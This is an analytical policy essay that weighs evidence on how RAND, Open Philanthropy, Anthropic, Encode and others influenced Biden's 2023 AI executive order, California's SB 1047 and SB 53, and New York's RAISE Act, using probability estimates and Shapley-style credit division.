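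The closest agreement is on the number 10²⁶, which appears in both the testimony and the order. Two people working separately could have chosen it, because it was the next power of ten above the largest existing models. Still, the match is some evidence that Alstott and the order's drafters were in contact. It can't show who suggested the number, because a group's requests can follow a draft as well as influence it. Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order, and if he was already helping with the drafts, he may have been recommending to the Senate what he knew the White House was planning.

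The recommendation closest to licensing fared second worst, after the safe harbour. Alstott had been promoting his licensing proposal since at least April. If RAND had been free to write section 4 as it liked, the section would probably include something like licensing. Its absence is only modest evidence that RAND lacked that freedom, because a president would struggle to create a licensing system without Congress, and RAND's researchers would have known that.

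### Where the reporting rules came from

An earlier document is much better evidence that RAND originated part of the order. On 19 April 2023, more than six months before Biden signed the order, Matheny (2023) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Defense Department use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The act is a Cold War–era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence, according to a critical Mercatus Center paper on the order. Section 4.2 of the order uses the same act to require reports on the same three things, but puts the Commerce Department in charge.

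The thresholds are less similar. Matheny suggested covering clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, but even 1,000 of the fastest chips on sale in 2023 would have fallen far short of the order's 10²⁰ operations a second. His threshold for training runs was 10²⁷ "bit operations". If one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, fairly close to the order's threshold for training runs.

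Many people in 2023 wanted the government to know more about advanced AI, but the combination of this law with these three kinds of report is distinctive. Say that there was a 60% chance of Matheny proposing it publicly in April if RAND was its source, and a 20% chance if RAND wasn't. The ratio of 3 moves a prior of 30% to 56%. The spokesperson's word "initial" adds a little, because it implies that RAND made its suggestions before officials had settled on their own. An unnamed AI researcher, whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico, thought this was the important point. In the researcher's view, helping officials to carry out their own priorities is "technical assistance", whereas being the "initial recommender for key provisions" made RAND an "influence operation". If "initial" deserves a ratio of 1.5, the estimate rises to about 66%. (The spokesperson didn't specify which provisions, so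 it shouldn't rise further.)

The main reason for doubt is that Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House, in its science office and at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, who worked there too and later became the White House's special adviser on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI, as he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Anyone who believes this will soon want to know who owns the big clusters and what they are training. Matheny could have been telling senators about an idea he and his former colleagues had discussed while in the White House, in which case RAND was the first to publish the idea but didn't originate it.

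Buchanan's views are a rival explanation to RAND's influence, because he held them before Matheny joined RAND, but they are a poor rival to the safety community's influence. He came from CSET, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy's money at the time, and Matheny had hired him into the White House. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". That may well be true, but it doesn't show where his ideas came from.

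Some of section 4 extended powers that the government already had. According to Biden's notice to Congress, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the rules on foreign cloud customers built on an order that President Trump issued on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. So the part of Alstott's first recommendation about checking customers had a precedent from before Matheny or Alstott joined RAND.

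White House lawyers might also have found the Defense Production Act without help. Chief of staff Jeff Zients told ABC News that Biden had directed his team to "move fast and pull every lever", and a president who doesn't want to wait for Congress has few laws he can use to make companies hand over information.

Another likely source of the testing requirements is the set of promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which included testing their models before release and protecting the weights. The White House's published version highlighted biological weapons, cyber capabilities, and models' ability to use tools and copy themselves. The order's temporary list of test results to report is very similar: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Nothing in Alstott's testimony resembles that list so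 closely. Officials were reusing the promises that autumn. Buchanan said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that a G7 code of conduct, released on the same day as the order, was "built heavily" on them.

### What White House insiders said

Officials gave several accounts of how the order came about, and RAND has little role in any of them. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog. Fortune (2023) reported that months of meetings preceded the drafting. Biden's science advisory council and his cabinet each discussed AI twice, and he questioned technology executives and civil society advocates. ABC News reported that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead on national security recommendations.

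Barack Obama also had a part. TheBlaze, citing NBC News, reported that Obama discussed AI with Biden by phone in June 2023, gave Zients, Reed and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan his views on the order, and helped lay the groundwork for the companies' promises. The account came from aides to Biden and Obama, who had an incentive to credit the two presidents rather than a think tank.

Fortune (2023) reported that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Biden had watched at Camp David, "helped inspire" the order. Reed said only that if Biden hadn't already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune treated something the president had seen as a cause of what he did. People make the same jump when they go from RAND's analyses "informing" the order to RAND having written it.

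These accounts explain why Biden wanted an order better than they explain who worded section 4.2. His alarm at fake pictures of his dog, for example, doesn't explain the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Someone with technical knowledge had to supply such details, and RAND's help would have mattered most there.

Buchanan's remarks are the closest thing to an on-the-record account from a drafter. At CSIS in December 2024, he said the "same people" had written the administration's main AI documents, and that the order made an earlier White House blueprint for AI rights more concrete. He praised Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the blueprint, and didn't mention RAND when explaining how the order developed. But the interviewer, Gregory Allen, who had testified beside Alstott, hadn't asked about outside help. Officials rarely volunteer that someone else wrote part of their text, so the omission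 is hardly evidence against RAND's involvement.

Buchanan said more about think tanks in general, telling ChinaTalk that on subjects as complicated as the chip supply chain, technical knowledge from a policymaker or a think tank author is "a huge value above replacement". This is a claim about counterfactual influence from someone who saw the process. But a professor who advises students to learn the technology would be expected to say this, and he was talking about chips.

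Even if RAND did originate the core reporting rules, the order might have contained similar rules without RAND's involvement. Officials already cared about computing power, companies had already promised to run tests, and Biden wanted his staff to use every available authority. An evaluator might reasonably estimate that, without RAND, there was about a 25% chance that the order would not have included compulsory reporting. It is much more likely that the details would have been different.

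Later events slightly support the view that some such rules were coming anyway. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but in 2026 he signed an order on advanced AI that included some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. So even an administration hostile to Biden's approach came to want part of it. But by then AI was far more capable, and the officials who wrote the new order could copy from the old one.

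### Whether donors directed RAND

The money is the best-documented part of the case. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, for the total of $16 million in Cruz's letter. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. He used the first for a technology policy training programme and a fund for research on questions facing policymakers. The October gift also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023). Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended both gifts, so the funder clearly had AI policy in mind.

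A gift without instructions is evidence that the donor didn't give orders. It doesn't rule out subtler pressure, because a chief executive who hopes for another gift has a reason to keep the donor happy. The October gift came too late to pay for much work on the order, but Matheny may have known it was coming.

In his congressional testimony *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, given on 8 March 2023, before either gift, Matheny (2023) asked the government to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. The April gift therefore can't have bought that opinion. Open Philanthropy had been funding his work at CSET since 2019, so the testimony doesn't rule out an earlier influence. But the funder said it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work", and the Washington Examiner, which has been critical of these ties,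 acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. This is the same kind of selection as with the Senate offices that wanted AI fellows.

Liberty Nation reported that critics also pointed out how closely the order's reporting rules resembled Open Philanthropy's priorities. This is another preference match. If a donor funds people because they share its priorities, they will propose what it wants whether or not it asks them to.

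In a footnote that appears in all three testimonies, RAND says that it avoids conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure, and that it has "policies to ensure intellectual independence". RAND would print this whether or not a donor had influenced a particular witness, so it is very weak evidence of independence. RAND also promises there to reveal who paid for its published research, but notes that testimony "is not a research publication". None of the three testimonies mentions Open Philanthropy, so the senators who heard Alstott in September would have had to learn about the April gift elsewhere.

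There is no sign that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to put in the order, and an evaluator should put the chance that it did at 5% or less. Critics have a stronger argument that the donors didn't need to give instructions. Sixteen million dollars can pay for many AI researchers, and the person choosing them already held views that the donors liked. The gifts probably increased the AI policy work that RAND could offer the White House. That would give the donors some influence over the order even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had seen a draft.

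### Records that could change these estimates

| Claim | Estimate | A record that would raise it | A record that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND gave the White House draft text | About 85% | A dated RAND draft with wording that survives in the order | Drafts on which RAND only commented |
| RAND originated the core reporting rules | About 65% | A RAND memo older than officials' first outline | A White House outline with the same plan from before April 2023 |
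| Donors directed RAND's proposals | 5% or less | A message from the donor setting out a provision before RAND proposed it | Matheny's own notes on the plan from before he dealt with the donor |

Cruz asked RAND for some of these records. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists his five requests, which include every document that RAND had given the federal government since January 2021. A full answer would probably settle whether RAND supplied draft text and might show where the reporting rules came from. The list of meetings he requested is less useful because it starts in June 2023, after Matheny had made the proposal in public. Cruz didn't ask for RAND's correspondence with Open Philanthropy, so even complete answers wouldn't test the charge against the donors.

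Reporters can request the Commerce and Homeland Security departments' records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the White House's files are more likely to contain the first outline of section 4.2. The public can begin requesting those files under the Presidential Records Act in January 2030, though Biden could have restricted access to confidential advice for several years beyond that.

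## Testing rival accounts of the California and New York laws

California's legislature publishes each version of a bill, the committee analyses and the names of the groups that sponsored it, so outsiders can check many kinds of claims about SB 1047 and SB 53 that they couldn't check about the 2023 executive order.

There are many accounts to check. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Anthropic for the state laws. In 2026 Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, how Encode had helped to pass them. Scott Alexander had already published an account of SB 1047's defeat from the bill's supporters on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote both California bills, said that SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to his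 office. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) quotes Governor Newsom as saying "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry".

### The two California bills

SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

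Wiener then introduced SB 53, which began as a much smaller bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the February 2025 text as largely a whistleblower bill. That text also included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. The later columns of this table come from analyses that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published in July and September.

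| | February 2025 | 8 July 2025 | September 2025, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Protects workers at AI developers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects only employees who handle safety risks |
| Safety plans | Nothing | Large developers publish them | Large developers publish them |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | Nothing | Large developers publish their assessments | Large developers send the state confidential summaries |
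| Outside audits | Nothing | Nothing (the committee added them a week later, to start in 2030) | Nothing |
| "Large developer" | Not applicable | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same, with revenue over $500 million |

### Whether Anthropic caused a "regulatory frenzy"

Sacks wrote in a post on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His statement combines claims about how much the states were legislating, who caused it and whom it hurt.

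An official of the National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted by PYMNTS, said that state legislators had introduced roughly 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 100. Other organisations count fewer because they define an AI law more narrowly. Only two of the laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were about the safety of frontier models. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* says that they would be the first AI safety measures that any state had enacted.

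| Who counted | Laws in 2025 | Largest share that SB 53 and the RAISE Act could make up |
|---|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures | About 100, in 38 states | 2% |
| Transparency Coalition | 73, in 27 states | 3% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 20 that could affect private AI development or use | 10% |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* includes bills that had passed but were still unsigned, as the RAISE Act was when Sacks wrote. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure laws, found that the main subjects were deepfakes, chatbots and health care. Fifteen states passed laws on deepfakes, and four regulated chatbots after reports of teenage suicides. The official from the legislatures' conference said that Congress's inaction was a key reason the states were acting, as it had been with data privacy. So even if Anthropic had written both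 frontier laws itself, it would have been responsible for a small fraction of what Sacks was complaining about.

He may have meant only the laws that matter most to AI companies, and SB 53 was the most prominent of the year. A claim about Anthropic's part in SB 53 is easier to defend, but the dates still fit poorly. In 2024 the company hesitated over an early version of SB 1047. It wrote to Newsom only after Wiener had amended the bill, and said only that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reported that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 "just days before it officially passed". By then Wiener had been promoting the expanded bill for two months.

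A late endorsement doesn't rule out earlier influence in private. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Nobody has published what Anthropic advised, but its letter of support praised SB 53 for using disclosure rules instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. If Anthropic's advice also favored disclosure rules over mandates, its influence made California's law milder.

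Sacks's point about startups is also hard to reconcile with the text of SB 53. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers are covered only if they train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and they have fewer obligations. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have wanted stricter rules for them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still warned that it could squeeze out startups. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI probably affects many more startups, because it covers businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

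Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress was moving too slowly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true. A forecast by Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the Trump White House, is better evidence. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Ball put the chance that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September at roughly 75%. If that was right, the endorsement could have added at most 25 percentage points to that chance. It probably added much less, since Ball may have expected Anthropic to support the bill and Newsom also had other reasons to sign.

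Anthropic therefore helped SB 53, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reasonably suggested that Anthropic might help persuade the governor. But the records contradict the claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the states' laws, and they give little support to the narrower claim about SB 53.

### From the veto to the governor's experts

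In Revanur's account, SB 1047 led Newsom to convene a group of experts, whose recommendations became "the core bones" of SB 53, and Encode then got the bill to cover AI models that companies use internally. She was speaking to potential donors and recruits, but she conceded that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory".

The first link, from SB 1047 to Newsom's group on frontier models, is sound. Newsom announced the group on the day he vetoed the bill, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) dates his request to the same month. In 2023 he had ordered state agencies to examine generative AI, so he might have sought more advice at some point without SB 1047. But the group was plainly a response to the bill, since both concerned frontier models and he announced the group alongside the veto.

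At the time, SB 1047's supporters didn't consider the group a success. Alexander, relying mostly on anonymous sources from the campaign, compared the group to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer and wrote that the veto meant "nothing gets regulated at all". A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Alexander's pessimism means that Revanur's "delayed payoff" is an explanation from hindsight and wasn't the plan, though her account could still be right, since a campaign can have benefits that nobody foresaw.

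Alexander blamed the veto on wealthy donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This is plausible, but like many accusations against safety funders, it rests on a motive and a relationship. A campaign would also find it more comfortable to believe that it lost to billionaires than that it lost the argument.

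Later evidence weakens one of Alexander's claims. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and Alexander wrote that nobody opposed the bill for that reason. But in 2025 the Chamber of Commerce and its allies told Wiener that small companies could build dangerous models too, and said this was consistent with their position on SB 1047. They may have been using the argument tactically, but the governor's experts also warned that thresholds based on company size could miss important developers, so the concern wasn't only an excuse.

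80,000 Hours (2026) gave one section of its written summary of the episode the heading "SB-1047 had to fail so SB-53 could succeed". Revanur came close to saying this in the interview. She said that for Encode to pass a bill in California, "it took getting the first one vetoed", and that one "could even make the argument" that SB 53 had needed SB 1047 in order to pass as it did. But most of the benefits she listed didn't require SB 1047 to fail. The campaign for it had built a coalition, introduced legislators to the subject and got Newsom's attention. The exception is the expert group, which Newsom convened when he vetoed the bill. The heading is also true in a trivial sense, because if Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had the stronger law and Wiener would have had no need for SB 53.

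### From the experts' report to SB 53

The claim that the experts' recommendations became the core of SB 53 is about half right. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute were already in the bill's February text, and the experts didn't publish their draft until March 2025 or their final report until June, so neither provision can have come from the report. Both had been in SB 1047.

The timing fits much better for safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. Wiener added them in July, three weeks after the final report, and Encode AI (2025) announced that the amendments would "codify" the report's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length for each of these provisions in its September analysis, but the committee also said that the bill drew on SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. Transformer observed that the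 experts had mostly recommended what Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. Many of the ideas in SB 53 had therefore gone from SB 1047 into the report, and then from the report into SB 53.

SB 53 also departs from the report in important ways. The final bill requires no audits, although the experts favoured independent checks on companies' safety claims. It also includes a threshold based on a developer's size, which they cautioned against. The experts wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular legislation.

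The report probably mattered more as an endorsement than as a source of ideas. One of its three leaders, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. A governor learns more from her endorsement of similar policies than from another letter by the bill's sponsors. Newsom would also have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had asked for. Anthropic cited the report in its letter of support, and the trade groups cited it in their objections, so both sides evidently thought it would influence him.

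The AI safety community had some access to the report. Its reviewers included Markus Anderljung of the Center for Governance of AI and Helen Toner of CSET, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. Deborah Raji, who has criticised the attention paid to speculative dangers, helped write it. In their comment, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI praised a section on whistleblowers that the draft already had. Comparing the March and June versions would show which reviewers' suggestions the experts adopted.

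### Who kept internal deployment in the bill

AI companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Revanur said that SB 53 covers this "internal deployment" primarily because Encode negotiated hard against companies that wanted the coverage removed. This is the closest she came to saying that the bill would have been different without Encode.

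The idea of overseeing AI inside companies could have come from a source other than Encode. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June that oversight of AI should extend to "internal testing and safety controls", and noted that laws on other high-risk technologies, such as biological research, already apply inside laboratories. The July text then required companies to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models. Encode was a sponsor by then and may have suggested the wording, but anyone who had read the report could have suggested it too.

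The confidential summaries of internal deployment weakened an earlier requirement to publish, though they could look like a late gain in the committee's September analysis, which lists them among the recent amendments. Encode can plausibly claim that it prevented the provision's complete removal. Around the same time, the bill lost its audits and its protection for contractors, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. A provision that survived those cuts, even in a weaker form, probably had determined defenders.

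Encode was in a position to influence SB 53. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and its legislature lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sources. Encode's Adam Billen testified beside Wiener at a committee hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. But the other two sponsors had the same access. Anthropic described the internal-use summaries approvingly in its letter. Encode told CalMatters, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

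The trade groups' letter confirms that the provision for internal-use summaries had opponents, but not that Encode overcame their opposition. The groups called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that hackers might obtain the documents. They raised these objections after the summaries had become confidential.

A claim of credit, like the boast to donors, deserves a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 2. If an evaluator starts with a 25% chance (odds of 0.33) that the provision would have disappeared without Encode, Revanur's claim raises the estimate to between 29% and 40%. She also described the result slightly inaccurately, as a channel for employees to raise the alarm about internal deployments. The law has companies send the summaries and deals with employees' warnings separately.

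The Public Press tried to find out who had changed the bill. Wiener said soon after its passage that he couldn't recall the details, and his staff didn't answer further questions. The reporter's findings were unflattering to Encode, whose vice president Sunny Gandhi defended limits on whistleblower protection as a way of balancing the public's interests against companies' trade secrets. (A grant from the Tarbell Center, which has safety-minded donors, supported the article. If the grant had any effect on the coverage, it didn't protect Encode.)

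### How SB 53 changed the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act had different authors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* pointed out that the act, like SB 1047 before it, dealt with frontier models. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

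Revanur said that what had happened in California made Encode's work in New York easier. SB 53 can't have made it easier to get the RAISE Act through New York's legislature, which passed the act before California's legislature passed SB 53. SB 1047 may have helped by showing that a large state's legislature would pass a frontier AI bill.

SB 53 did affect the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December. Leading the Future and OpenAI lobbied her to bring the act into line with SB 53, according to the Public Press. She then sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language taken almost word for word from the California law. Bores and Gounardes resisted and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability.

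California's SB 53 may have made it easier for Hochul to sign a bill, while also giving industry a milder text to ask for. Advocates who count New York's RAISE Act as a further benefit of SB 53 should subtract whatever the New York law lost in the process. Encode's role is also harder to establish in New York. Revanur said outside groups in other states rarely get the kind of role that sponsorship gave Encode in California. The accounts from Encode, the Public Press and Project Liberty don't describe Anthropic as having any role in the RAISE Act.

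### Why the credits don't add up

Encode, Anthropic, the experts, Wiener and Newsom can all truthfully say that they helped SB 53. Project Liberty says that the Transparency Coalition "played a key role". These claims are compatible because any number of people or groups can help with a law, but only one of them can be "principally responsible" for it.

Suppose a labour union, a safety group and an AI company all back a bill that needs the support of any two of them to pass. None of the three is necessary, because the bill would still pass if any one of them stayed out, but each can truthfully say it helped.

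If the bill instead needs all three groups, it fails when any one of them stays out, so each can correctly say that the law wouldn't exist without it. If each takes 100% of the credit on that basis, the total is 300%, compared with zero under the first rule. Counterfactual influence is a good measure of what would have changed if one group had stayed out, but the results for different groups aren't shares of a whole.

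The same thing happens with probabilities. A bill might have an 80% chance of passing with four backers, a 30% chance if any one of them withdraws, and no chance with none. Each backer then adds 50 percentage points, given the support of the other three. If four donors spent $1 million on one backer each, every donor could report a cost of $20,000 per point. Together they would be claiming 200 points, but the four backers raised the bill's chances by only 80, at a cost to the group of $50,000 per point. The $20,000 figure is the right one for a donor deciding whether to withdraw while the others stay, but the $50,000 figure is the right one for judging what the four achieved together.

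The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to 100%. Under his method, a bill's supporters join one at a time, in every possible order, and the credit in each order goes to the supporter whose arrival makes the bill pass. Three supporters can join in six orders. If any two are enough to pass the bill, the second to arrive always gets the credit. Each supporter is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

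Credit was less evenly split in California, because a bill there normally needs the governor. Suppose SB 53 needed Newsom plus either the safety groups or Anthropic. The safety groups complete the winning combination only when they join second, right after Newsom, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The same is true of Anthropic. Newsom gets the credit in the other four, so his share is 67% and theirs are 17% each. These shares depend entirely on the assumed rule, and nobody knows the real one.

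The union example also shows that a movement can be necessary even when no single member is. If two of the three supporters are safety groups and both stay out, the bill fails. SB 53 probably fits this pattern fairly well. If Encode had stayed out, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action would still have been involved, and Wiener would still have wanted a bill. An evaluator might give a 10% chance that Encode was necessary for California to pass some frontier AI law in 2025.

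Without the safety community as a whole, the chance that California would have had no frontier AI law by the end of 2025 is much higher, perhaps 75%. Encode and the Center for AI Safety were two of SB 1047's three sponsors. The third, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive group that, by Alexander's account, mainly wanted CalCompute. Wiener reportedly got the idea for the bill at gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed AI. Alexander adds that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to a state senator, evidently Wiener, who took it seriously, but the story is second-hand and Alexander doesn't claim it shows much. Without these people and groups there would probably have been no SB 1047, and so no veto and no expert group. California might still have passed a law because Europe had already legislated and the companies had already made voluntary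 commitments, so another legislator could have put similar rules into a bill.

### Whether a weaker or stronger law would have passed anyway

Once Wiener had introduced SB 53, a weak law was likely whatever the advocates did next. The February version, which contained whistleblower protections and CalCompute, passed the California Senate 37–0 in May, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it. That version had no safety plans or incident reports, though people sometimes quote the vote as support for the later version. In 2024 Ball had suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as whistleblower protections or transparency rules, and predicted that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. The advocates' influence after February 2025 was therefore mostly on what the law contained.

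It is much less clear whether they could have got a stronger law. Revanur thinks SB 53 was probably "the strongest possible thing that could have passed at that particular time". Encode had agreed to give up the audits, so it would be uncomfortable for her to think otherwise. The best evidence for her view is that Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier. Wiener was also negotiating with technology companies until late in the session, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

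Legislators weren't the obstacle to the audits. The committee that added them approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The final version passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk, with 18 more votes than it needed in the Assembly and eight more in the Senate. Newsom might well have signed a bill that included the audits, since his own experts had recommended independent evaluation and the audits wouldn't have begun until 2030.

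Revanur points out that the Illinois legislature passed a bill with third-party audits in May 2026. OpenAI supported that bill but had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53, so the Illinois vote is weak evidence of what was possible in California eight months earlier. An evaluator has little reason to move far from even odds on whether Newsom would have accepted the audits.

The answer may be in Wiener's correspondence with the governor's office. When the Public Press asked for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allows, but doesn't require, the legislature to withhold such messages. Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed during the negotiations, presumably has its own messages from those weeks and could publish the ones about internal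 deployment.

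## How accusations change the evidence that follows

In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed all of Encode's messages about SB 53, suspecting that a rival, perhaps Elon Musk, was behind the group. Encode has had good reason to be careful with those messages since. Accusations of hidden backing lead reporters, lawmakers and opposing lawyers to ask for records, and some of those records answer questions that nobody could answer before. But accusations also make people careful, so what the accused say afterwards is less reliable evidence of what happened.

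### Records of a White House hire

The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article on Ben Buchanan relied on government hiring and pay records. Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Buchanan, who ran CSET's CyberAI project, to help craft the administration's AI policies. Buchanan was brought in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for his pay.

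The arrangement was made about two years before Politico investigated Horizon, so whoever did the hiring and payroll paperwork had no reason to slant it for a dispute that hadn't started. That paperwork is good evidence of who hired Buchanan, by what legal route, who paid, and roughly what the job was.

The personnel file doesn't show that CSET's donors told anyone what to do. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET didn't mean the think tank or its donors were "dictating their opinions or objectives". A personnel file would be unlikely to mention donors' instructions even if there were any, so their absence is only weak evidence that donors gave none. The headline said the nonprofit had "shaped" policy, but the records only show that someone on leave from it worked on policy at the government's expense.

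The article also suggested a commercial motive. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, Buchanan helped design the controls on chip exports to China, and in a 2025 letter Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. The dates make this less suspicious, because Buchanan's article on computing power appeared in 2020, before Moskovitz invested, and Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first broad controls. The company may simply have liked a policy that already existed.

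Buchanan told the Examiner that he had taken leave from a Georgetown professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records support part of this reply, since they show a lawful route into government and federal reimbursement. His claim about whom he answered to rests on his word, and almost anyone accused of serving a donor would say the same.

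Suspicion can also change what later records contain. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. An evaluator who looked only at his 2026 holdings wouldn't learn that he personally owned the shares while Buchanan was in the White House.

### Questions from Congress

In December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the new US AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists three signers from each party. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), they objected that NIST was planning research grants without announcing a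 competition. They also complained that outside groups studying AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", and asked NIST to hold those groups to its usual scientific standards.

The lawmakers didn't name the groups expected to receive grants. Politico identified one as RAND, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a major technology company. RAND had just helped with Biden's executive order. The lawmakers did cite a RAND report on AI and biosecurity in a footnote, as a worrying example of research that hadn't gone through academic peer review. A spokesperson for the committee's chairman would neither confirm nor deny that the lawmakers meant RAND, and RAND didn't answer questions about a partnership.

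The same spokesperson said that NIST staff told committee staff on 2 November about a plan to fund two outside groups with no apparent competition. In December NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The agency wouldn't say whether its staff had mentioned RAND at the November briefing. Both accounts could be true if NIST changed its plans when Congress objected. Notes taken at the briefing would be better evidence of the original plan than anything either side told a reporter six weeks later.

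Neither NIST's answer to Politico nor the lawmakers' letter showed that RAND had received a grant or that donors had influenced the agency. The letter's signers weren't trying to stop the institute. Ten weeks later, three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined a request for another $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

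Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans made a much broader request in a letter on 21 July 2026, asking acting attorney general Todd Blanche to investigate "foreign-linked" groups trying to influence American AI policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They wanted the Justice Department to find out whether groups were properly disclosing money connected to hostile governments, whether any that lobbied on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents, and whether nonprofits were being used to hide foreign influence. They relied mainly on two Bitcoin Policy Institute reports, along with an OpenAI post and Fox News coverage.

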